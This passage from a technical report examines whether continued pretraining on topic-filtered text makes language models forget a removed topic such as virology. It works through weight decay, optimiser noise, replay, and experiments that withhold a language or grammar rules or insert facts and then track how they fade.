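Shrinking a weight doesn't always change what the model computes. Transformers usually normalise the vector at each position before each layer, dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. If the vector halves in size, so does the divisor, and the layer receives the same input. This holds until the vector is so small that the constant added to the divisor to prevent division by zero starts to dominate. With a typical constant of 10⁻⁶, this happens when the root mean square falls to about 0.001.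 With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and weight decay of 0.1, an embedding with 2,048 entries and a length of 0.5 would need about 800,000 steps to shrink that far.

Normalisation cancels shrinkage only when all of a layer's weights shrink by the same proportion. If training on the retained text keeps some weights at full size while the topic's weights shrink, the topic's contribution to the layer still falls relative to the rest.

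The two-weight model from the discussion of gradients shows how this can happen. Training on the retained text keeps w₁ near 1 but gives w₂ no gradient, so weight decay shrinks w₂ from its initial 0.5. After 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, w₂ is 0.497 and the topic prediction has fallen from 1 to 0.998. Eventually w₂ approaches zero and the prediction comes close to the 0.6 of a model trained from scratch. Weight decay can therefore remove knowledge that the gradient from retained text leaves unchanged, but at this learning rate it takes 1.5 million steps to bring w₂ below 1% of its starting value.

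In a transformer, many of the weights that help recall a fact about influenza probably also help recall facts about other subjects. Training on the retained text keeps rebuilding those weights, as it did during pretraining, so the formula overstates how much they decay.

The formula can also understate the loss, because it accounts for shrinkage but not for interference from new updates. When Bordt and colleagues varied the weight decay in models trained on inserted test questions, the effect of the questions faded faster than the formula predicts, and it faded even with no decay. The formula also treats updates as independent, although each one depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Virology papers seen early in pretraining may have shaped features that the model then used on later text, which reinforced them. Those features can remain after decay has removed the early updates.

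Bordt and colleagues nonetheless use the formula as a rough guide to large runs they could not afford to repeat. For OLMo-7B, they calculate that updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to practically nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, the same holds for the first 10%. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those stages. This conclusion is best read as a heuristic about individual examples seen once, early in training. A subject such as virology recurs throughout pretraining, so its later documents would have replaced whatever decayed.

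The OLMo-7B figure also shows roughly how much training it takes to erase knowledge by decay. An update made 40% of the way through the run faded away over the remaining 60%, about 1.5 trillion tokens.

### How far random pushes move a parameter

Adam's steps hardly depend on the gradient's size, so how far a parameter moves depends on how consistent its gradients are. If the gradient g is the same at every step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|. Their ratio is 1 or −1, so the parameter moves by η at each step and by ηt after t steps.

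Suppose the gradients are independent from batch to batch, average zero and have a typical size σ, so that √v̂ is about σ. Each gradient enters the average m with weight 1 − β₁, which shrinks by a factor β₁ at every later step. These weights add up to 1, so a batch with gradient g eventually moves the parameter by ηg/σ, which is typically about η in size. Because these moves are independent and average zero, their expected squares add up to about η²t after t steps, and the typical displacement is about η√t.

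At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a steady push moves a parameter by 0.01 in 100 steps, while random pushes take 10,000 steps. The gap widens at lower learning rates: at 10⁻⁵, the steady push needs 1,000 steps and the random ones need a million. Luo and colleagues use this difference to explain why a model stops producing something long before it loses the underlying features. The results of their tests at three learning rates are consistent with this explanation.

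Most real gradients lie between these two cases. If a parameter is pushed up in 50.5% of batches and down in 49.5%, the average push is 1% of a full step. After t steps, the steady part of its movement is 0.01ηt and the random part is about η√t, so the random part is larger for the first 10,000 steps. In a shorter run, a small systematic gradient against the removed topic would be hard to distinguish from noise.

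### Why noise may not reach the topic

Optimiser noise doesn't usually carry a parameter far, because the loss pulls it back. Suppose the loss on the retained text rises by ½ax² when a parameter moves a distance x from its best value. The gradient there is ax, so the pull grows with distance, and the parameter ends up fluctuating around its best value. If moving in some direction in parameter space doesn't change this loss, a is zero along that direction and nothing pulls the model back. Noise could then carry the model further along it, eventually damaging features used only for the removed topic.

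However, the noise also comes from the retained text, so in the two-weight model it never reaches w₂. More generally, when a model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text, the average squared gradient along a direction equals the curvature of the loss along it, the quantity a above. A direction with a weak restoring force therefore has little noise, and one with no restoring force has none.

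Adam weakens this protection because it rescales each parameter separately. Suppose the retained example is (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0). Its gradient is always ten times larger in the first entry than in the second, but Adam moves both entries by about the same amount. Plain gradient descent never moves the weights along (−0.1, 1), the direction that leaves the prediction for this example unchanged. Adam does: if it changes each entry by 1 unit, the weights move about 0.9 units along that direction. The example still limits the movement, since changing both entries equally also changes its prediction. But Adam's divisors and the model's internal features shift during training, so later updates may not exactly cancel earlier ones, and the remaining changes can accumulate.

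Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained existing models further on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay, and measured which parameters received gradients. In the five models with untied embeddings, 35% to 51% of the parameters in the input embedding table never received a gradient, so no noise entered them. Every parameter outside that table received at least some gradient. Any noise-free directions there must therefore be combinations of many parameters, and Adam's rescaling can carry noise into those.

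Output embeddings behave differently, because every batch lowers the logits of absent tokens. This push is tiny but consistent, so Adam enlarges it to nearly a full step. Over 120 steps, the net displacement of the parameters with the smallest gradients was between 67% and 90% of the total distance they travelled, where 100% would mean a straight line.

To test whether these enlarged steps caused forgetting, Han, Song and Park raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output table alone, which almost stops updates to parameters with very small gradients. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. The change reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven of eight models, and the eighth was unstable at its best learning rate. Switching off weight decay in two of the models barely changed forgetting.

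In a short run on very different text, a steady push on the output table caused much of the damage, and weight decay caused hardly any. Topic filtering should cause less of this damage, because the retained text still uses nearly the whole vocabulary. When Han, Song and Park trained two of the untied models on English instructions instead, freezing the output table prevented less than 3% of the forgetting. The steady push also mostly affects which words a model produces, so it probably suppresses behaviour more than it removes internal features.

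### Both forces over a low-budget run

The table applies the formulas to runs of different lengths, all with a weight decay of 0.1. The first row is a run in which Liu and colleagues adapted a four-billion-parameter model to Telugu, with a learning rate that rose briefly to its peak and then fell along a cosine curve. The last two rows have as many steps as the second training stage of O'Brien and colleagues, at two illustrative learning rates. The displacement columns assume no restoring force, and the steady one also assumes a push that never changes direction.

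| Steps and learning rate | Share of old updates left | Displacement by a steady push | Displacement by random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, peak 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| 2,000 at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.4% | 0.06 | 0.0013 |
| 2,000 at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 94.2% | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| 11,921 at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 96.5% | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| 11,921 at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 70% | 3.6 | 0.033 |

In the run in the second row, decay shrinks a weight of 0.02 by 0.00012, or 0.6%, while random pushes move it by about 0.0013, or 7%. Decay can still have the larger effect on a fact that depends on many weights, because it shrinks them all together, while random changes partly cancel. If a fact depends on the sum of 10,000 such weights and the pushes on them are independent, noise changes the sum by about 0.07% and decay by 0.6%. The true effect of noise is probably larger, because a single batch moves many weights in a coordinated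 way. Both effects are still small at this learning rate.

Weight decay and optimiser noise are harder to dismiss at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. In the last row, decay has removed 30% of every old update, and random pushes could have moved an unconstrained weight of 0.02 by more than its size. Raising the learning rate back to a pretraining level and training for 12,000 large batches might therefore cause real forgetting. However, that run would use about 50 billion tokens, and retained text would be rebuilding the shared weights throughout.

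The learning rate determines whether weight decay or optimiser noise acts first over a very long run. At learning rate η and weight decay λ, decay works over about 1/(ηλ) steps, while the time noise needs to move a parameter a given distance grows as 1/η². Lowering the learning rate therefore slows noise more than decay. In the grammar models of Luo and colleagues, decay determined how fast the models forgot only when 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise alone would have taken. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, 1/(ηλ) is about 333,000 steps, or 167 times the length of the 2,000-step run.

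A developer could try to speed this up by raising λ. Halving the old updates within 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would take a λ of about 11.6. Han, Bordt and colleagues varied the decay used in pretraining and found that a value of 10 could make the model substantially worse. In a short continuation, a decay that strong would also shrink everything the developer wants to keep, and training on the retained text would have only 2,000 steps to rebuild it.

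More moderate increases had some benefits in their experiments. They pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with different decay values, then fine-tuned them on the same tasks. After fine-tuning on reasoning problems, models pretrained with a decay of 1.0 performed best, except that 0.3 was best for the model trained on far more text per parameter. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between loss on training text and on unseen text, which suggests that those models retained less detail about particular documents.

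That is less promising for erasure than it looks, because the same models had clearer internal features. Simple classifiers reading their internal activity were better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones and at sorting news articles by subject. Han, Bordt and colleagues applied the decay while the models were still training on the full range of text, so the gradient could rebuild whatever was useful. They call the improved ability to learn new tasks plasticity. It could be a drawback for a developer who wants a topic to stay erased, since the model might also relearn that topic more easily.

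## Experiments that stop showing a model part of its training data

The formulas for weight decay and drift give how far the parameters move, but not how far they must move before the model loses a piece of knowledge. Luo and colleagues measured this in small transformers. They trained each model on a full dataset, then withheld part of the data and continued training, in some runs for ten times as long as the original training.

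### An artificial grammar with half its rules deleted

Most of their experiments use an artificial language whose hidden structure they know completely. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols from the level below, and further rules replace each of those with another pair. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the model reads. Every symbol has six equally likely rules, each producing a different pair, and the six pairs act as synonyms. No two symbols on a level share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the starting symbol.

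Luo and colleagues trained a model with 12.6 million parameters on a million batches of 128 new sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences from the reduced grammar. They did not penalize the model for using a deleted rule or mix in any of the earlier data (replay). Each sequence uses 15 rules, so only one in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, of the original sequences avoids all the deleted rules.

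They tracked three things during the continued training:

- **Generation.** The model writes sequences freely, and a parser counts how many of the rules in them are deleted ones. The rate starts at one half.
- **Representation.** The software takes a sequence built from kept rules, swaps one pair for a deleted synonym, and compares the model's internal activity before and after the swap. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two pairs as the same symbol. Swapping in a different symbol altogether shows how low the similarity goes when the meaning really changes.
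- **Use in context.** The model predicts the last token of a sequence in which the rules leading down to that token are kept ones and all the others are deleted. To do well, it has to understand deleted rules without producing any.

The model soon stopped using the deleted rules in its output, first those at the bottom level and last those at the top. The time this took grew roughly as 3 to the power ℓ/2, where 3 is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom. Long after that, the similarity was still close to 1, and predictions from contexts full of deleted rules were still close to the best possible. Both measures got worse together, but only after orders of magnitude more steps.

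In between, the model could read the deleted rules but hardly ever wrote them. Even when Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it usually identified the symbol behind them and completed the sequence with kept rules. The grammar is a poor guide to a removed topic in this respect, because nearly every context in it has an acceptable continuation made of kept rules, whereas a question about the influenza genome has no correct answer outside virology.

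### What causes the slow loss

Four tests on the grammar address why the representations eventually decay. In one, Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate η. Tripling it made the deleted rules disappear from the output three times as fast and the representations decay about nine times as fast. The time to suppress the rules therefore scales as 1/η, and the time for the representations to decay scales as 1/η². This is the expected pattern if a steady push causes the suppression and accumulated noise causes the decay. The distance from the old parameters also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk.

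They also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down any token whose logit was already 8 below the highest, which makes the token about 3,000 times less probable than the most likely one. The rate of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so the continuing push against deleted rules did not cause the decay. Another steady gradient could still be responsible, because the kept rules also produce gradients, but any other cause would have to produce the 1/η² scaling too.

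The last two tests acted on the parameters directly. Strong weight decay made the representational loss happen sooner. Pulling the parameters towards their old values delayed it, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output. Evidently, a model can stop producing something after its parameters have changed only slightly, and it keeps the features if the parameters stay that close to their old values. Briefly continuing pretraining at a low learning rate also keeps the parameters close to their old values, even if the developer isn't trying to preserve anything.

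Relearning in the grammar is harder to interpret. For one of the trained models, Luo and colleagues restored the full grammar at various points and counted the steps the model took to relearn the deleted rules. While its representations were intact, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. But it relearned the bottom-level rules more slowly than a new model, because it first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed before a probe could detect any damage to the features. Slow relearning may therefore mean that a model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but assigns it extremely low probability.

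### Withholding a whole language

The same group repeated the experiment with natural text and found much weaker support for the idea that knowledge persists. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on 3.28 billion tokens of passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They then trained it on English alone, at 32,768 tokens per step and a constant learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵.

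The model stopped using French in its free writing before about 100 steps, or 3.3 million tokens. If training on the bilingual text resumed by then, the model returned to its old French loss almost immediately. By 1,000 steps, or 33 million tokens, it relearned French almost as slowly as a model trained only on English. A run of that length is about 1% as long as pretraining, so it would cost a developer far less than pretraining again.

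Other measurements suggest that most of this was real loss rather than deep suppression. Luo and colleagues compared the model's final-layer activity on French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with the words shuffled. After about 100 steps, the two grew more and more similar, which suggests that the model was representing less of the sentences' meaning. A coherent French passage also stopped helping the model predict the next sentence. The results were similar when they withheld English instead, paired English with Turkish, or switched off weight decay, though they ran each continuation only once.

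Interference from the English text looks like a better explanation for the French loss than slow drift, since the two languages share one small set of parameters and a single vocabulary table. According to the formulas for drift, random pushes would move a parameter by only about 0.002 in 1,000 steps at this learning rate, while a steady push could move it by 0.06. Weight decay would remove only 0.6% of the old updates. But the cause of the French loss is still unknown, because the tests that pointed to noise were all on the grammar.

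Other experiments have found the same abrupt forgetting. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025), models switched from one language to another halfway through training. Their loss on the first language rose sharply and stayed high, whereas it kept falling slowly in models trained on both languages after the halfway point.

Results in speech recognition are similar, though a small remnant of the first language survived. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on German speech for 8,400 updates and then switched them to French. To see how much German was left, they connected each model's changing audio encoder to its old German decoder. After 4,000 updates on French, this combination correctly predicted 25.9% of the next word pieces, compared with 25.4% when the decoder received scrambled input.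 Some of that collapse may come from a mismatch between the new encoder and the old decoder. Across their experiments, models relearned a lost language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it, and the advantage depended on the lowest layers, which process raw sound. This advantage is small, but the switch came well before the models had finished learning the first language, so it had little time to become established.

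How much survives may depend on which part of the model is measured. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) reports on small text models whose training switched from English to German or Finnish. In the transformer layers, their activity on English sentences stayed fairly similar to what it had been before the switch, with cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.87. In the embedding layer, the similarity was close to zero after one pass through the new data. Han, Song and Park also traced much of the early damage in their Korean experiment to a vocabulary table, so switching languages may be an unusually destructive test.

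Luo and colleagues also trained two released code models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, on 1.95 billion tokens of Python rewritten to use a single style of indentation or a single way of inserting values into strings. Suppression again came before representational change, but only in some cases. The experiment is weak evidence about removing a topic, because formatting involves little factual knowledge and every file uses the style that competes with the removed one.

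### Capacity and saturation

The bilingual models were small, and small models have less room for two languages. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with six million parameters. They pretrained one model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice for making the best use of compute, and another on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like their pretraining data. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one was near capacity and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

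Two further comparisons separate the effects of model size and pretraining length. Models of the same size forgot more when they had been pretrained longer, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining loss. But spare capacity alone did not protect a model. When Marek and colleagues made the penalty weak, every model reached the target Spanish loss and forgot a great deal of English. The Spanish loss does not direct new learning to unused parameters, so a model with plenty of spare capacity can still overwrite what it learned earlier.

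Greater size may nevertheless reduce interference. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted an artificial task into the pretraining of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, adding 100 examples every 100 batches. In the neurons that contributed most to the task, they compared the gradient from the task with the gradient from the ordinary text around it. The cosine between the two averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters and varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. Between sets of examples, the larger model also retained more of what it had learned.

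That experiment is closer to topic filtering than a language swap is, since the missing material is rare and the rest of the text is ordinary. However, the gaps lasted only 100 batches, and the task consisted of three-token sequences unlike anything in normal text, so it probably had less in common with the surrounding text than virology does. In a simpler regression model, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks lost nearly everything between exposures, while wide ones kept enough for learning to accumulate. They attribute the difference to the error remaining on the common tasks, which wide networks fit so well that the gradients from those tasks become weak and overwrite little.

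Larger networks may also store new learning in different units from earlier learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained simple image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. In small networks, the units most active on the first task overlapped heavily with those most active on the second, but this overlap generally shrank as the networks grew. Networks of every size still ended with low accuracy on the random labels, so the smaller overlap was not enough to preserve the old answers.

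Once models are large, extra size also seems to reduce forgetting only modestly. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found low to moderate forgetting in released models after further pretraining on a specialised domain, and only marginally less in bigger ones.

Saturation probably matters less for filtered text than for Spanish, because the model already knows most of the filtered text and needs to free less capacity to learn it. A saturated model could still improve on the retained text by reusing the capacity that held the topic. Saturation varies enormously between models. The bilingual model saw about 96 tokens per parameter, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained saw about 80. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, and results from lightly trained models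 could understate how much these small models forget.

### Learning rate and replay

Marek and colleagues also varied the learning rate. They trained six-million-parameter models to a fixed loss on English, then to the same loss on Spanish. Models that learned Spanish at a higher rate forgot more English, but lowering the rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. At low rates, the number of steps needed to reach the Spanish loss was inversely proportional to the learning rate.

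This fits the account of drift from the grammar experiments. Lowering the learning rate with ηt fixed reduces the damage from noise but leaves whatever damage comes from learning Spanish itself, which would explain why lowering it further eventually stops helping.

Replay, which here means holding a model's predictions steady on samples of its old training text, prevents far more forgetting than a low learning rate does. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replay almost eliminated forgetting, and samples the model wrote itself worked as well as real ones. With replay, a developer can also use a high learning rate and finish training sooner without the usual forgetting.

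It takes very little replay to have this effect. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on general web text after fine-tuning with

L = L₀ + A Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E,

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of replay. They fitted A, B, E, α and β separately for each kind of text. Putting 30 million tokens into their formula gives these increases in loss:

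| Fine-tuning text | 41M parameters, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B parameters, no replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| General web pages | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Text that resembles the pretraining data causes little forgetting even in a small model, and filtered text resembles it more closely than anything in the table. Much of what remains in the right-hand columns is E, about 0.05 or 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to raising the learning rate again after it was lowered during pretraining, which makes the model slightly worse even if it trains only on its old data. Anyone measuring what a model forgets on filtered text should therefore also continue training the same checkpoint on unfiltered text. Otherwise, a general decline from restarting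 could be mistaken for forgetting of the topic.

Continued pretraining on filtered text is effectively training with nearly 100% replay that leaves out only the topic. The model keeps training on everything else, and so keeps using any features the topic shares with it. Any documents the filter missed would also replay some of the topic. For example, the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used let through any document with only one of its terms. In the table, 1% replay prevented most of the damage in the small model, but that 1% was drawn from all of the pretraining data, and a few scattered virology pages may do less.

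Self-generated replay would undermine erasure, because a checkpoint that writes about virology 1% of the time would put virology into 1% of the replayed text. A developer who used such text to protect the model's general abilities would have to filter it too. Developers have a reason to use replay, since it can also help with new material. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing in generic web text made a small set of specialised documents up to 1.87 times as effective.

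### How closely these designs resemble topic filtering

These experiments probably exaggerate forgetting mainly because they cut so much text. The bilingual experiments removed half the text, and the grammar experiment removed nearly all of the original sequences. Cuts that large upset the balance reached in pretraining far more than a filter that removes a few per cent of the documents. The speech models and the models Marek and colleagues trained on Spanish also switched to data very different from their earlier training data, so training had a large error to correct at the start of the new phase.

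These experiments exaggerate the suppression in particular, because the removed material competed directly with the text that remained. In the bilingual passages, a French sentence could follow any other sentence, so every sentence break in the English-only text taught the model not to write French. Every point where the grammar had once allowed a deleted rule likewise taught the model not to use it. Filtered text competes with a removed topic in this way mainly at the start of documents.

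Small models and small batches both make forgetting faster. The bilingual model had 34 million parameters, about a two-hundredth of the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the gradient measurements by Huang and colleagues suggest that interference is much stronger at that scale than at a billion parameters. Its training also used only 32,768 tokens per step. With the 4.2 million tokens per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, the 1,000 steps that nearly erased French would take 4.2 billion tokens. That is still under 1% of their pretraining run, so batch size alone does not make the French result irrelevant to a short run. The learning rate could matter as much. If noise caused the forgetting, halving the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵ would quadruple the number of steps it took.

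The effect of shared structure is less clear. English text still activates whatever features of meaning the model uses for both languages, and the reduced grammar still uses all 24 symbols at every level. This should help preserve the old features, but it also exposes them to more interference, because the retained text keeps changing the same parameters. Turkish has much less in common with English than French does, yet Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern, so neither effect seems to dominate. Both effects might be weaker for a specialised topic.

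The models in these experiments had trained heavily on the material before it was withheld, which biases the results towards persistence. By then, roughly half of the bilingual model's 3.28 billion training tokens had been French, and the grammar model had trained on a huge number of examples of each deleted rule. A given fact about a virus may appear in only a few dozen of a language model's training documents. Knowledge learned from so few examples could well be easier to lose than a grammar rule, and none of these experiments tests that kind of knowledge.

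## Experiments that insert facts and watch them fade

The grammar and language experiments withheld material that the models had seen in enormous amounts. Other researchers have tested the opposite case by inserting a few made-up facts or test questions into a model's training text and measuring how quickly the effect fades during ordinary training. Their results are the strongest evidence against the thesis, because a model often loses most of what it gained within a few thousand steps, even though nothing in the later text contradicts the inserted material.

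### Fictional facts in a real pretraining run

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo, using OLMo's own data. They added passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to some batches. They inserted 40 passages ten times each in the same words, 40 ten times each in different words, and 40 only once, with repeats 100 steps apart. They then continued ordinary training for another 1,500 steps.

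For each passage, they wrote 15 sentences and measured the log-probability the model gave to the final phrase. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine several of its statements. The log-probability, ℓ, jumped after each insertion and then fell. Adam spreads the effect of a batch over several steps, so they took the highest value within 50 steps as the peak. They define retainability as the share of the gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

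R(t) = (ℓ at t − ℓ before the first insertion) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before the first insertion).

A value of 1 means that the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it is back where it started. Plotted against the logarithm of t, retainability fell in a nearly straight line:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a log(t₂/t₁).

The decay constant a, the share of the peak gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold, was between 0.14 and 0.26 for the 7-billion-parameter model. This definition uses base-10 logarithms. Chang and colleagues write only "log", but another of their results indicates base 10. They extended each line to the point where retainability reaches zero and reported the logarithm of the number of tokens at that point, typically about 11. In base 10 this is 100 billion tokens, which is plausible. With natural logarithms it would be 60,000 tokens, far less than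 one batch of 4.2 million.

For the checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, and for sentences copied from passages repeated word for word, a is 0.25 and the line reaches zero at 10^11.02 tokens, or about 25,000 steps. Retainability after t steps is therefore 0.25 log₁₀(25,000/t), which gives 60% after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. The last figure is an extrapolation well beyond the steps measured. The model loses as much between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 1,000 and 10,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slow. *FOREVER* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on a series of tasks. The loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster at the start of new training than later on.

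Rewording the passages usually slowed forgetting a little, but identical repeats produced a higher peak, so the two groups ended at about the same level. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, a was 0.25 for exact sentences after identical repeats and 0.21 after reworded passages. But at the last checkpoint, the model forgot sentences that combined several statements slightly faster if it had seen the reworded passages.

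Smaller batches made forgetting much faster per token. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the line in the example reached zero after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. The number of steps fell less, from about 25,000 to about 11,000, and resetting the optimiser may have caused some of that drop. A model in a small research run that takes many steps on few tokens could therefore forget a recent fact much sooner than one would expect from the token count.

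The experiments do not support the idea that more pretraining helps a model retain new facts. The immediate gain from an insertion was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion, although it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one. The last checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly, but its learning rate had fallen to about a third of the first checkpoint's. When all three checkpoints trained at the same constant rate, the last one lost this advantage.

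Chang and colleagues infer that a fact has to recur before the trace of its previous appearance fades, or the model never learns it well enough to state it. The facts a finished model can still state about an obscure virus are therefore a biased sample of those in the training text, consisting of the ones that came up often enough or that other text supported.

### Test questions repeated up to 144 times

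Bordt and colleagues inserted exam questions instead of fictional facts. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens, then spread the questions through the next 2.5 billion, repeating some of them 144 times. Afterward, the model did much better on these questions than on similar ones it had never seen. After another 12.5 billion tokens of new text, the researchers could no longer find any difference in accuracy, even for those repeated 144 times.

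Bordt and colleagues found that larger models forgot too. They inserted four sets of exam questions into OLMo-7B's training, four times each, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 further steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On two of the exams the model was no longer significantly better than before the insertion, and on the other two it kept an advantage of about two points. The 1-billion-parameter version lost 96% of a 15-point gain much sooner. Its forgetting curve matched the larger model's when the researchers stretched it by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two parameter counts.

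Weight decay accounts for only part of these losses, since the effect of the questions faded faster than the old updates shrank. Stronger decay did speed up forgetting in the small model. Bordt and colleagues plotted forgetting over 62,500 steps at the usual decay of 0.1 and over only 120 steps at the strongest of their four settings. Without decay, forgetting was somewhat slower, and the questions repeated 144 times kept a small advantage at the end. For OLMo-7B, a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ would have removed only about 27% of the old updates over the 25,000 steps. Interference from new text probably caused most of the remaining loss, though accuracy can also drop sharply when the right answer's probability falls only slightly below a wrong answer's.

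Forgetting seems to require new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off and the model kept an advantage on the inserted questions. A developer who trains repeatedly on a small filtered corpus should therefore expect less forgetting than one who always has new documents.

Models also forget text other than exam questions. *Hubble* (2025) trained a set of models for studying memorisation, on data that included Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times. The models' memory of these passages peaked when the insertions ended and then declined. At the end of training, it was weaker in models given the passages early than in models given them late.

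In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model retains of a real document after seeing it once. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with 7,814 documents inserted, and compared the result with the official model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. After 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 68% of the gain in a document's log-probability remained. This fell to 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 updates and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Their first reading came about 500 updates after insertion on average, so the true losses were larger. The line from the OLMo-7B example, if also started 500 updates after insertion, would give about 72%, 41% and 15%. The close match is partly luck, because the models and learning rates differ, but it supports the general shape of the curve well beyond the range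 that Chang and colleagues measured.

### Counting forgetting in learning rate instead of steps

If interference moves the parameters away from a fact, the number of steps should matter less than how far each step goes. With Adam, that distance depends mainly on the learning rate. A natural measure of the time since a fact was last seen is therefore the cumulative learning rate,

Λ = Σ η_s,

summed over all steps s after the exposure. A thousand steps at 10⁻⁴ give Λ = 0.1, as do ten thousand at 10⁻⁵.

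Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, tested this while fine-tuning models to name the web page that a search query leads to. Their largest run covered 201 million pages. A model usually still ranked the right page among its first ten answers when Λ since the last exposure was below about 0.29. It had forgotten half the query–page pairs by 0.42 and nearly all of them above 0.56. The number of steps since the last exposure predicted forgetting less well than Λ did. Near the end of one run, the model retained pairs followed by 5,900 steps at a low learning rate just as well as it retained more recent pairs. Weight decay was zero, so it cannot have caused the forgetting.

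As a second test, Xu and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with between half and four times the usual batch size, scaling the learning rate to match. In every run, 67% to 72% of the gain survived between Λ = 0.035 and Λ = 0.21. They also compared runs on 8 million and 32 million pages, and having more pages to learn did not increase forgetting once they matched the amount of training after each exposure. The later updates caused the forgetting, and there was no sign that the model had run out of capacity.

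The results from OLMo 2 support the same conclusion. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak gain, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept up to 82%. The early documents gained about four times as much at first, so by the end the two groups were about equally detectable, and testing only the finished model would have missed the forgetting. Banaei and colleagues caution that a document's position also determined which other text surrounded it, so they could not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

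Xu and colleagues argue that their measure, Λ, also accounts for the results of Chang and colleagues, but it explains only some of them. If retainability falls with the logarithm of Λ, a lower constant learning rate moves the line to the right without changing its slope. The learning rate fell by a factor of 2.35 between the 500-billion-token checkpoint and the last one, so the point of complete forgetting should have come later by the same factor. It came later in five of six comparisons, by factors of 2.2 to 4.9, and earlier in the sixth. Several of the slopes also became shallower, which Λ alone does not explain.

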